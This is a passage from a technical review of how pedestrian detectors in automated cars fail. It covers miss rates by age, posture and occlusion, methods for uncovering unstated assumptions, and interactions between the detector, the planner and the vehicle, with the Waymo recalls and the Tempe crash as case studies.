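|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 points | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 points | 3.4 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 points | 1.5 |
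| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 points | 1.3 |

Of the eight detectors, CSP, which is specialised for pedestrians, has the smallest gap between its miss rates for children and adults, but it misses half of the children. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, misses the fewest children. Choosing the detector with the smallest gap would therefore almost double the number of missed children compared with Faster R-CNN, so a safety requirement should limit the miss rate for each group as well as the gap.

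At night, the average miss rates rose to 63 per cent for children and 38 per cent for adults. The night result for children is uncertain because the only data set recorded entirely at night contains just 68 children.

Later work has extended these tests. *LTV-YOLO* (2026) proposes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians and notes that traditional data sets lack age labels and often fail to represent young people in varied conditions. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) examines a step after detection, in which language models decide whether to yield to pedestrians. The most detailed results on posture come from 2025.

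### Posture and partly hidden people

Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, all with bounding boxes more than 60 pixels tall. The data set gives the direction each person faced and the positions of 17 points on each body, such as the knees and eyes, and records which points are hidden. The researchers used these points to work out automatically whether the legs were together and whether an elbow was bent.

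At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rates differed as follows:

| Comparison | Increase in miss rate |
|---|---|
| A lower-body joint hidden rather than visible | 21.1 points |
| An upper-body joint hidden rather than visible | 12.2 points |
| A point on the head hidden rather than visible | 4.7 points |
| Legs together rather than apart or bent | 6.8 points |
| Elbows straight rather than bent | 4.9 points |
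| Side view rather than front view | 3.0 points |
| Side view rather than back view | 6.3 points |

The side-view result matters because pedestrians crossing in front of a car usually appear side-on. People with their legs together are often standing still, perhaps at a kerb waiting to cross.

The figure for the lower body reflects both the effect of hidden legs and how much of the person is visible overall, because a parked car that hides someone's ankles often hides their knees and hips too. Masking only the legs in otherwise unchanged images would help to separate these effects.

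Hiding the left ankle raised the miss rate by 6.4 points for Cascade R-CNN but by about 32 points for MGAN, a detector designed to handle partly hidden pedestrians. Cascade R-CNN had the lowest overall miss rate and the smallest gaps, so a detector does not have to depend strongly on visible legs.

### Small size or too few examples?

Children are small and rare in the data, so either their size or their rarity could explain why detectors miss them. Li and colleagues suggest that size may be responsible, because small bounding boxes contain little information. They show that children and undetected pedestrians tend to have smaller boxes, but this would also be true if detectors missed children because the data contained too few of them.

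Differences in pixel height alone could produce a gap in miss rates between children and adults almost as large as the one Li and colleagues measured. In the earlier test on JAAD, the miss rate for fully visible pedestrians was 46.8 per cent at heights of 50 to 75 pixels and 8.0 per cent at 100 to 200 pixels. Suppose that these rates apply equally to children and adults, and take invented shares in which 80 per cent of the children but only 30 per cent of the adults are in the smaller group, with everyone else in the larger one. The detector would then miss 39 per cent of the children and 20 per cent of the adults.

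Testers can find out which explanation is right by comparing children and adults at the same pixel height. If the gap disappears, size is responsible, and possible remedies include a longer focal length, a higher resolution or a lower speed. If a gap remains, the detector has trouble with children's proportions, clothing or movements. More images of children may then help, which developers could check by training the same detector on different numbers of them. For the safety requirement, however, testers should compare children and adults at the same distance, because the car's stopping distance is the same for both.

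A pedestrian's size can affect detection in more than one way. Zhang and colleagues doubled the width and height of the Caltech images before running the detector, which reduced the log-average miss rate by a further 3.7 points. Enlarging an image adds no information about the pedestrian, and they attribute the gain to a better match with the images used for pretraining. Part of the difficulty therefore came from the difference between the pedestrians' sizes and those the network was pretrained on.

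Pedestrians' size in the image does not explain the posture differences well. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis with only pedestrians taller than 110 pixels, every difference kept the same sign, and the average gaps for legs, elbows and viewing direction changed by less than 1.5 points.

Rarity does not explain all of the posture results either. Straight elbows were three times as common as bent ones in the test data, yet the detectors missed people with straight elbows more often. Back views were the rarest of the three directions, but the detectors found people seen from behind most reliably. Since the detectors were trained on other data sets, these frequencies are only a rough guide to those in their training data.

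Other results suggest that training data matter. *A Shape Transformation-based Dataset Augmentation Framework for Pedestrian Detection*, published in 2019, evaluated pedestrians with unusual width-to-height ratios separately. The baseline detector performed better on this group when artificially reshaped pedestrians were added to its training data. Khoshkdahan and colleagues also trained a small general detector, YOLOv12-S, further on CityPersons, where fewer than 30 per cent of pedestrians are fully visible. Before this training, the detector's miss rate rose by 32.7 points when the left ankle was hidden; afterwards, it rose by 20.9 points. However, the gap in miss rate between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, so a data set that corrects one assumption can strengthen another.

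### How a reasonable assumption becomes false

In the example at the start of this section, a requirement of 35 pixels was just sufficient for a child of 1.0 metre at 50 km/h. A developer who had checked that case would have had good reason to accept it. Several later changes could make it unsafe without altering the detector:

- **Speed.** If an update allows the car to drive at 60 km/h, it needs 44 metres to stop but still detects the child only from 34 metres.
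- **Camera.** If a new car model has a wider lens with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, it detects the child from 29 metres, too late even at 50 km/h. It detects the adult from 49 metres, so a test with an adult-sized dummy would still succeed at both speeds.
- **Image processing.** If engineers halve the width and height of the images to save computing time, they also halve the focal length in pixels. The car then detects even the adult only from 29 metres.
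- **Region.** If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainier region, where wet roads allow braking at only 4 m/s², the stopping distance at 50 km/h rises to 38 metres. Other regions may have steeper streets, denser crowds or more people in long clothes that cover their legs.

Repeating the old detector tests would not reveal the changes in speed or braking, because the same network gives the same results on the same stored images. The change of lens would go unnoticed too if the stored images came from the old camera.

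The developer could have written that 35 pixels is enough for pedestrians at least 1.0 metre tall, at speeds up to 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 1 second, braking at 5 m/s² and a focal length of at least 1,170 pixels. The engineer who later raises the speed limit to 60 km/h could then see immediately that the requirement no longer holds.

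## What evidence brings unstated assumptions to light?

A developer who records the limits of the 35-pixel requirement can list only the assumptions somebody has noticed. To find the others, engineers can search for cases that break a written contract, examine the trained network or look for patterns in its errors. They can also change one property of a pedestrian at a time, or ask reviewers which assumptions the requirement depends on.

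### A contract and its counterexamples

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) start from the strictest claim, that the trained network gives the specified answer for every input. They then relax it to the assume-guarantee contract that Burton later used in the causal model, ∀i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)). Under this contract, the output must satisfy the guarantee G only for inputs that satisfy the assumptions A. No real detector does this for every such input, so they require the guarantee to hold with more than a target probability among the inputs that satisfy A.

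Their example requirements leave the limits open: a pedestrian X pixels wide and Y pixels high, with C per cent of the body hidden. For the earlier camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a developer might write this contract:

- Assumptions: the pedestrian is at least 1.0 metre tall, at most 34 metres away and at most 35 per cent hidden.
- Guarantee: the detector reports a box that overlaps the pedestrian's labelled box by at least half.

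The strict form of the contract is false if there is a single counterexample, an input that satisfies the assumptions but leads to an output that violates the guarantee:

∃i ∈ I: A(i) ∧ ¬G(i, M(i))

In the submitted version of the paper, Burton and colleagues suggest using this negation as a goal for search-based testing. For example, a program could start with a simulated pedestrian 20 metres away, vary the person's height, distance and clothing, and keep each change that lowers the detector's score. If the score falls below the threshold while the scene still satisfies A, the program has found a counterexample.

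Suppose the counterexample is a wheelchair user who is 1.3 metres tall, fully visible and 25 metres away. The contract does not mention posture, so failing to detect this person violates it, and the engineers learn that they had assumed pedestrians would be upright. They can improve the detector or add "upright" to the contract's assumptions. If they only add the assumption, the detector will still miss the wheelchair user, so they have to show that the rest of the car protects that person.

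The contract covers only people at least 1.0 metre tall, so if the detector misses a child who is 0.9 metres tall, that is not a counterexample. A reviewer can still challenge the height limit because it is now written down. The search can vary only the properties for which the simulator has a setting, and finding no counterexample does not prove that the contract holds.

### Does the network rely on legs?

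The 35 per cent limit does not specify which part of the body is hidden, so it also assumes that the part does not matter. A parked car hides the legs, while an umbrella hides the head. Burton and colleagues point out that an ordinary test set may not reveal that a network concentrates too much on the lower body, because it gives an overall result.

They therefore trained a SqueezeNet, a small neural network, on CityPersons and examined its feature maps, which are grids of numbers that show where in the image a learned pattern occurs. They used a visualisation method to trace this activity back to the pixels and picked out maps that responded to the lower body. They then covered the lower half of every detected pedestrian in a test set of 383 images from Munich. They counted a map as active if its average value in the lower part of the pedestrian's box was higher than its average over the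 whole map.

The ten selected maps were active in 80 to 85 per cent of cases when the lower body was visible, but in only 5 to 25 per cent when it was covered. Two of the maps may be listed twice, because two pairs of entries come from the same block of the network and have identical figures for the uncovered images. In one of these pairs, however, the figures for the covered images are 5 and 25 per cent, and the paper does not explain why they differ.

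The experiment is good evidence that the network has learned patterns associated with the lower body, but it does not show how much detection depends on them. Burton and colleagues chose the maps for their response to legs and measured activity in the same area they then masked, so a large drop was likely. They do not report how many pedestrians the detector missed after the masking. Other maps may respond to heads and shoulders strongly enough for the detector to find the person anyway. The sample also excludes everyone the detector had missed before the masking.

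Engineers could answer the question for this network by running it on the masked images and counting the misses. They would have to repeat the count for other detectors, because Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hidden legs affect some detectors far more than others.

### Errors that recur in video

Engineers can also work backwards from the errors. *Considering Reliability of Deep Learning Function to Boost Data Suitability and Anomaly Detection* (2020), which Gauerhof reprints, did this with a pedestrian detector trained on JAAD. The scene changes little from one video frame to the next, so an error that persists is probably caused by something in the scene rather than by random noise.

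The researchers took eight test videos, recorded in different weather at a plaza and on a street. They marked each image as wrong if it contained at least one false negative or false positive, a step that a program can do. They then inspected the long runs of wrong images by eye and sorted the errors into ten categories. The study does not link these categories to assumptions, but most of them suggest one:

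| Error category | Assumption it may point to | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Partly hidden pedestrian missed | Enough of the body is visible | More such training images |
| Fully visible pedestrian missed | Pedestrians are near enough to appear large | More such training images |
| Camouflaged pedestrian missed | People stand out from the background | More such training images |
| Box shifted from the label | Labels are accurate | Better labelling |
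| Label missing | Annotators marked everyone | Better labelling |
| False detection on a random object | None obvious | More images of such objects |
| False detection on a signpost, lamppost, traffic light or barrier pole | Narrow upright shapes are people | More images of such objects |
| False detection on a tree or branch | Narrow upright shapes are people | More images of such objects |
| False detection on a statue | Human shapes are people | More images of statues |
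| Same pedestrian detected twice | The software removes surplus boxes | More images and better labelling |

The two labelling categories concern the test as much as the detector. When the detector's box was shifted from the label, it usually fitted the pedestrian better than the label did.

Most of the errors at the plaza came from a video recorded on a snowy day. The inspection showed that most of the errors involved two people who were hard to distinguish from the background, and that snow was not the main reason. An engineer who compared only error rates by weather might have ordered more recordings in snow. One of the two people stood at the entrance to a shopping mall and the other was near the car, where a miss could cause an accident. In a street video, by contrast, many of the missed people were far away on the pavement, and the detector found the pedestrian who was crossing the road.

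The researchers propose adding the suggested images, retraining the detector and repeating the inspection until the detector is reliable enough. They also recommend including extra examples of rare, dangerous situations. The categories come from one network and eight videos, so they are only a starting point for another detector. Somebody also has to notice what the errors have in common.

### Automatic searches for weak subsets

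In larger data sets, a program can do part of the sorting. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) start with a list of attributes such as age, clothing colour and occlusion. They crop each pedestrian from the test images and use CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to choose the description that fits best. A search program then examines every subset defined by one or two attributes and ranks the subsets by error rate and size.

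The first test of the method used photographs of celebrities' faces, which a general image classifier had to recognise as "person". The classifier was right for 94 per cent of the photographs overall but wrong for 69 per cent of those showing women in hats. It often chose "artifact" instead, probably because it treated the hat as the main object. A developer would be unlikely to think of writing "people do not wear hats" in a requirement, yet the classifier's results depended on that assumption.

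A Faster R-CNN detector tested on BDD100K had an estimated error rate of 22 per cent on one of its five weakest subsets, compared with about 6 per cent overall. That subset contained 14 per cent of the pedestrians. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred in the weak subsets for this detector and for a second network, tested on Cityscapes. For a third network, tested on railway scenes, the main attribute was age.

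The skin-colour result calls for caution because Li and colleagues found almost no average difference between people with light and dark skin. BDD100K contains many night scenes, and CLIP may label people in dark images as dark-skinned. In a manual check of Cityscapes, only 55 per cent of the dark-skin labels were correct.

*HiBug2* (2025), which presents a similar method that uses a language model to assign labels, responds to this concern by arguing that a few wrong labels hardly change a subset's average error rate. That is true, but some labels are wrong far more often. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that only 56 per cent of the Cityscapes pedestrians labelled "young" were young, although 99 per cent of those labelled "adult" were adults.

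Suppose a detector misses 12 per cent of the people labelled "young" and 6 per cent of those labelled "adult". If x is the true miss rate for young people and y the rate for adults, then

0.56x + 0.44y = 12 and 0.01x + 0.99y = 6

which gives x ≈ 17 and y ≈ 6. The adults in the "young" group had hidden a large part of the problem. Gannamaneni and colleagues use an equivalent correction, which assumes that the detector is no more likely to miss people whom CLIP has labelled wrongly. Their experiments show that this isn't always true. On artificial data with poor labels, the corrected rates were either close to the truth or too high. They consider an overestimate safer than an underestimate, although it may also lead developers to collect images for the wrong group.

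Before the search, Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who appeared small in the image, because CLIP cannot label them reliably and their size would have dominated the results. The researchers also consider these pedestrians less relevant to safety, since they are usually further away. But a child may appear small at a distance where the car already has to brake, so a developer who applies the same filter could miss the assumption about height from the earlier example.

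### Hypotheses in whole phrases

A list of attributes also describes relationships poorly. The labels "bicycle" and "partly hidden" do not specify what is in front of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to propose complete descriptions, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A second model, which processes both images and text, scores how well each object fits the description. The researchers keep a description only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

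One method, which uses a language model to describe a detector's typical failures, was tested against HiBug2 on a benchmark of more than 12,000 everyday photographs, driving scenes and face pictures. Three computer vision researchers had studied the errors of several detectors and written 21 descriptions of typical failures. The language model's 102 descriptions covered 90 per cent of these failures, and 74 per cent of its descriptions were relevant. HiBug2 produced 3,666 combinations of attributes, which covered 71 per cent of the failures, and only 36 per cent of the combinations were relevant. The same language model also judged relevance, so the comparison may favour its own descriptions.

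The descriptions also helped improve a detector. Ordinary further training on bicycle images raised its average precision for bicycles, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving more weight to images with a bicycle partly hidden by a person raised it to 33.6. This larger gain suggests that the description identified a real weakness, so it is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone.

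However, the benchmark cannot show whether the method finds failures that the three experts overlooked. To keep the comparison clean, Zhang, Wang and colleagues replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer wherever an error did not fit any of the experts' descriptions. The 90 per cent is therefore a share of the failures that the experts had already described.

### Changing one attribute at a time

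Poor performance on a subset of the test data shows a correlation, which may not be causal. If a detector misses more people in dark coats, the coats may be responsible, but people may also wear dark coats more often in winter, when the light is poor. A tester can separate the effects of coat and light with a contrastive evaluation, which uses pairs of images that differ only in the coat.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 such pairs, the detector finds both pedestrians in 900 pairs, only the one in the light coat in 70, only the one in the dark coat in 10, and neither in 20. It misses 3 per cent of the people in light coats and 9 per cent of those in dark coats. Distance, posture and lighting are the same within each pair, so they cannot explain the difference.

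The test depends on whether the images differ in only one respect. For *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition* (2025), researchers used an image generator to produce pedestrians with particular attributes. When they requested bald people, those shown as people of colour tended to wear suits or gym clothes, so the researchers specified a wider range of clothing. In a test with the original images, a detector that did badly on gym clothes might have seemed to struggle with bald heads.

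A driving simulator gives the tester more control, because the tester can show the same pedestrian in the same place and change only one setting. Gauerhof describes how Lyssenko and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to create pedestrians at many distances. But simulated people may lack the irregularities of real ones, so a tester should confirm an important difference with real photographs, even if only a few dozen matched pairs are available.

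### Explanations in terms of body parts

Feature maps are hard to interpret because nobody assigned them a meaning. In concept-based explanations, researchers start with a concept people understand, such as "leg", and look for it in the network. They typically train a small additional model to locate legs using only the network's internal activity. If it succeeds, that activity contains information about legs.

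According to Gauerhof, Schwalbe used this approach on body parts and found that the network's internal representation of them hardly depended on how large the person appeared in the image. Such a result could support a requirement that refers to body parts, because it suggests that the network represents legs in much the same way at different distances. Gauerhof warns against relying on it alone, since body parts may be hidden or badly defined. A detector may also contain information about legs without using it, so engineers still need to count misses with the legs covered.

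Some explanations highlight the image areas that mattered most to a detector. Researchers often check these explanations by deleting the highlighted areas and measuring how much the detector's score falls. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) examined this check on JAAD and PIE, another collection of street videos, and found correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 between the measured quality of an explanation and the strength of the detection. An explanation can therefore appear worse because the detector was less confident. This is a serious drawback for safety work, because the pedestrians who matter most often have low scores.

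### Guidewords and expert review

All the methods above need a trained detector or at least its errors. Reviewers can look for assumptions earlier, at the requirements stage. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts HAZOP (hazard and operability study) to camera-based perception. Engineers in the chemical industry developed HAZOP to analyse flows through pipes. They combine guidewords such as "more" or "less" with properties such as volume or pressure, and ask what would happen in each case.

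Molloy and McDermid argue that finding hazards is a creative process and that guidewords prompt analysts to consider departures from the intended design. Reviewers could apply guidewords to each assumption in the pedestrian contract. "Less" than 1.0 metre tall might suggest a toddler or somebody who has fallen, "more" than one person might suggest a parent carrying a child, and "other than" hidden legs might suggest an umbrella or an open car door. Each answer becomes a new contract entry or test.

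Experts may already know of an assumption that the detector's developers have not recorded. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025) used a detector based on body pose to collect pictures of pedestrians because, it says, conventional detectors often miss people who are lying down or have fallen. The paper gives no miss rate, so it does not show how large the risk is, but its remark is reason enough to test whether a detector misses such people.

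Guidewords prompt questions, but reviewers must supply the knowledge to answer them. A team of camera engineers may know how glare affects an image but not how a firefighter moves around a crashed car. Inviting a firefighter or a wheelchair user to the review may therefore uncover more assumptions than repeating it with the same engineers.

### Assumptions outside every list

The main objection to these methods is that each can reveal only what its attributes, simulator settings or reviewers can express. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge this for their attribute list. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that automatically generated hypotheses may be incomplete, and that a failure may go undetected if the test data contain too few examples of it.

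Errors can also be grouped without a predefined list of attributes. *VISLIX* (2025) groups similar misses and false detections, then uses language models to describe each group. Experts can examine the images and test the description. This can reveal an attribute that nobody had listed, but the groups may be too vague to act on. Gannamaneni and colleagues tried an older grouping method, DOMINO, on the celebrity photographs. Its top group contained 64 per cent of all the classifier's misses, and its descriptions were too general to identify what the images had in common.

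The car can also respond to a likely miss without anyone identifying the cause. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, 2026) describes a monitor that compares a detector's internal activity with that of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects images for which the two diverge. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3 per cent of the people in all images and 84.5 per cent of those in the images the monitor accepted, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The gain comes from setting difficult images aside, and the detector did not find any more people. Engineers would still have to inspect the rejected images to learn which assumption had failed.

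Another response is to combine methods that draw on different knowledge. In the benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, an average of 6.2 of the ten best matches for each failure were correct when the descriptions came only from the language model's general knowledge, 2.1 when they came only from patterns in the images, and 7.3 when they came from both.

The overlap between two independent reviews can give a rough estimate of how many assumptions both have missed. If one team finds 20 assumptions, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's list. If it has also found half of all the assumptions, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to overlook the same things, for instance because neither includes anyone who uses a wheelchair.

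## How do failures arise from coupling the detector to the vehicle and the road?

Interaction effects can arise from requirements that each seem reasonable. In the study of pedestrian crossings, the detector was allowed to miss a person in at most one image in five. Suppose it finds a pedestrian in four images, misses the fifth and repeats this pattern. The tracking software, which links detections from one image to the next, ignores anything not detected in five consecutive images, to filter out brief false positives. Both components meet their requirements, but the planner never receives the pedestrian's position.

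Engineers often call such a failure "emergent", which here means only that the whole system fails in a way that testing each part alone cannot reveal. An emergent failure can still be predictable. In the example, anyone who compared the two requirements could have predicted it. A detector's weakness in fog is not emergent, because testing the detector alone on foggy images would reveal it.

### Lenses, mountings and image processing

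Before an image reaches the detector, software adjusts its brightness and colour, removes noise and may compress it. Common compression methods divide the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and discard fine detail within each block. A distant adult 36 pixels tall covers only about ten blocks, so compression that looks harmless to an engineer could remove much of the detail that distinguishes the person from a post.

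A change in mounting height can leave the detector's boxes correct but make its distances wrong. In the earlier example, the camera was 1.3 metres above a flat road, and the feet of a pedestrian 40 metres away appeared 39 pixels below the horizon. A network trained with this camera can learn to associate that position with 40 metres. If a new car model carries the camera 20 centimetres lower, the same pedestrian's feet appear 1,200 × 1.1 / 40, or 33 pixels, below the horizon, a position that corresponded to 47 metres with the original camera. The detector would still pass a test that checks only the boxes, but the planner would receive a distance that is 7 metres too long.

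In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the CARLA simulator to test how unfamiliar camera heights affect detectors that estimate an object's three-dimensional position from one camera. They found that errors in estimated distance were a main reason performance dropped. Networks that learned distance directly and methods that calculated it from the ground erred in opposite directions. Averaging the two estimates improved generalisation to new heights by more than 45 per cent.

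A detector can lose almost all its accuracy on a real car. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) transferred a published detector to a car with five cameras and supplied the correct calibration, meaning the cameras' positions and optical properties. Its mean average precision for vehicles, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.041. Several corrections raised this to 0.420 without changing the network's trained parameters. The network could evidently still recognise vehicles, but a score of 0.420 does not make the car safe, and the figures do not cover pedestrians.

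To find the cause, the researchers gave the network images without content. Part of its internal activity stayed the same and followed the rows of the original camera's image, so they stretched this pattern to suit the new camera height. They also found that the time between images matters. One type of detector estimates an object's speed by dividing its change of position by this interval. If the estimated position is wrong by 20 centimetres, an interval of 0.5 seconds produces a false speed of 0.4 m/s, but an interval of 0.1 seconds produces 2 m/s, faster than most people walk. A faster camera can therefore make a standing pedestrian appear to move. They fixed this by updating the detector's memory at the old interval while still producing detections for every image.

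Other hardware changes reduce accuracy much less. *UniISP* (2026) describes an image-processing network that prepares raw camera data for a detector. In low-light tests, it reports a mean average precision of 32.1 out of 100 on images from a Nikon sensor after training only on images from a Sony sensor. This was 2.1 points below the baseline that used raw data. The drop may be smaller than in Zhu's result because the detector only had to draw boxes in the image, so it depended less on the camera's position.

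Camera settings can also affect detection. For *PaniCar* (2025), researchers filmed a car with flashing emergency lights in the dark at seven levels of light sensitivity. Faster R-CNN's confidence score for the car varied less at higher levels. If the score fluctuates around the detection threshold, the same detector could report an emergency vehicle steadily with one camera setting and intermittently with another. The test used one phone camera and one car, so it shows only that the setting can make a difference.

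There is also no sharp line between changed and faulty hardware. In the test bed for *VALISENS* (2025), a detector's mean average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.54 and then to 0.28 as the camera's condition worsened. At 0.54, the camera still delivers images and the detector still finds many objects, so an engineer may not notice that anything needs repair.

The way companies assign safety work can hide such couplings. Under ISO 26262, they rate hazards by severity, exposure and controllability, and components with the lowest rating, "QM" for quality management, need no special safety measures. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, note that image preprocessing units, AI accelerators and data pipelines often have this rating. In their example of hands-off driving, they rated unintended activation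 as QM in the malfunction analysis because the driver remains responsible. In a separate analysis under ISO 21448, they found that the perception software could wrongly judge the road to be within the ODD, which might lead to severe injuries. The example is a paper exercise, but it suggests how a company could replace an image-processing chip without repeating the safety analysis of the detector.

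### Misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 per cent of images. If the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the person in five given consecutive images is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. But misses often come in runs, as they do in fog. If one miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, the figure becomes

0.1 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.041

which is about 4,000 times higher. The overall miss rate can still be 10 per cent, provided that a miss follows a detection in only about 2.2 per cent of cases.

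At ten images per second, the detector with independent misses would lose a pedestrian for at least half a second about once in every three hours with someone in view. The detector with correlated misses would do so about every 12 seconds. The 0.8 probability of another miss is invented, and developers would have to measure it for their own detector. The example also assumes that this probability stays the same however long a run of misses has lasted. For a wheelchair user whom the detector hardly ever recognises, it may be close to 1.

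A brief gap in detection can lead to a crash even after the detector recovers. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated a car following another vehicle on a highway. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. The collisions happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. The study concerns deliberate attacks on lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, but ordinary missed detections could produce the same gap.

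### From a detection to the brakes

A planner's limits can turn a late detection into a collision. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a missed object increases the braking needed once the system finds it. A car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 2.4 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. If the detector finds the pedestrian 1.5 seconds later, only 19 metres remain and the car must brake at 5.0 m/s². If the planner limits braking to 3 m/s² for comfort, the car would stop in time after the early detection but hit the pedestrian at about 32 km/h after the late one.

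Sensor fusion, which combines the results from several sensors, can discard a correct detection. Fu and colleagues describe systems that favour the camera in clear weather and the radar in rain. Low sun causes glare mainly in clear weather, so a system that weights its sensors by weather alone might favour the camera just when glare hides a pedestrian the radar has detected.

Many detector errors have no effect on driving. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested a planner on the objects that two detectors, one using more compute than the other, would report at 1,440 recorded moments. The choice of detector affected the collision result at only 24 of them. But the test scored each moment separately, so it could not measure whether an error at one moment would make the next more dangerous.

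### Waymo's utility pole

On 21 May 2024, an automated Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the software and map of 672 vehicles, and its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
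- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was no other object nearby that the car would have avoided.

The filing does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the perception system had found the pole, and an ordinary detection test would have counted that as a success. The last condition could also mislead testers, because a rubbish bin beside the pole might have kept the car away from both. A test in a cluttered alley could therefore succeed where one in an empty alley would fail.

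The collision was only partly an interaction effect. Waymo updated the map to meet the company's own specifications near poles, which suggests that the old map did not meet them. The low damage score looks like a performance insufficiency. But according to the filing, neither weakness was enough by itself to cause the collision, so this is a good example of what ISO calls a multiple-point insufficiency. Waymo had updated both the software and the map in all affected cars by 6 June.

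NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a later recall of Waymo cars that correctly stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights but in some circumstances drove on before the lights went off. A test that ended when the car stopped would have missed this failure.

### Do better detectors drive better?

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, compared offline scores, calculated from recorded data, with closed-loop results, where the car's actions determine what it sees next. They put each of 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres.

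Average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.81 with a driving score that combines progress and violations, and 0.90 with the number of collisions. A score that also measures errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.91. Giving nearby objects more weight raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.96. Offline tests are therefore useful for a first selection of detectors, especially as they took about four minutes per detector, while the simulated drives took three days.

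Still, a correlation of 0.81 leaves about a third of the variation in the driving score unexplained. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end, and such large differences in quality make a high correlation easier to obtain. Every detector was also tested with the same tracking software and planner. Schreier and colleagues acknowledge that another planner might depend on different properties of the detections, so the result provides little evidence about a car with a different planner.

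Planners themselves can score better offline yet drive worse. When Zhu and colleagues gave a published planner conventional further training, its offline score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but its success rate in closed-loop tests fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent. The offline score measured the whole planned path, but the car follows only the first part before it plans again. A slight tendency to drive too fast in that part hardly affects the score, but it recurs in every new plan, so the excess speed builds up. Zhu and colleagues then trained the planner on the speeds and positions that its own plans would produce and rewarded it for keeping its speed changes within the human range, and the success rate rose to 95.2 per cent.

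How well offline tests predict driving also depends on which score is used. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on two benchmarks. A combined score for safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop performance, but the distance between the planned and recorded paths had no significant correlation. The score for avoiding collisions reached only 0.45, partly because most methods were close to the maximum. *iPad* (2025) tested another system at 20 stages of training and found that offline collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop results, possibly because the other road users in the offline test followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

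### Feedback from the car and other road users

A car's movement changes the images on which its next decision depends. When a car brakes, its nose dips. If its camera has a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a dip of 1 degree moves everything in the image up by about 21 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian 40 metres away then appear 18 pixels below the assumed horizon instead of 39, and software that does not correct for the dip estimates that the pedestrian is more than 85 metres away. The planner may release the brakes, which lifts the nose and makes the pedestrian seem close again. Each component responds correctly to its input. Tests on recorded images cannot reveal this cycle, because the images do not change when the planner brakes.

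Zhu and colleagues found another dependence of this kind in a planner trained on human driving. Its inputs included the car's acceleration, which showed whether the human driver had already started to brake, and the planner learned to slow down in response to that instead of the scene. This works on recordings, where the human brakes first, but an automated car has no human driver to provide the cue. The researchers found the problem by changing only the acceleration input. They corrected it partly by setting the acceleration to zero in half of the training examples.

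Other road users also adapt to automated cars. If the cars brake for everyone near the kerb, pedestrians may start to step out without waiting. Sudden crossings would then be more common than in the detector's training data, a distribution shift that the cars had caused.

Drivers may also misjudge an automated car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's automated test vehicles between September 2016 and March 2018. Another vehicle struck the test vehicle in 33 of them, 25 times from behind. These numbers are consistent with the test vehicles braking unexpectedly, but confirming that would require the cause of each crash and a comparable figure for human drivers.

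### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, one of these test vehicles killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, but the street was lit. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. NTSB investigators reconstructed what followed from the car's data:

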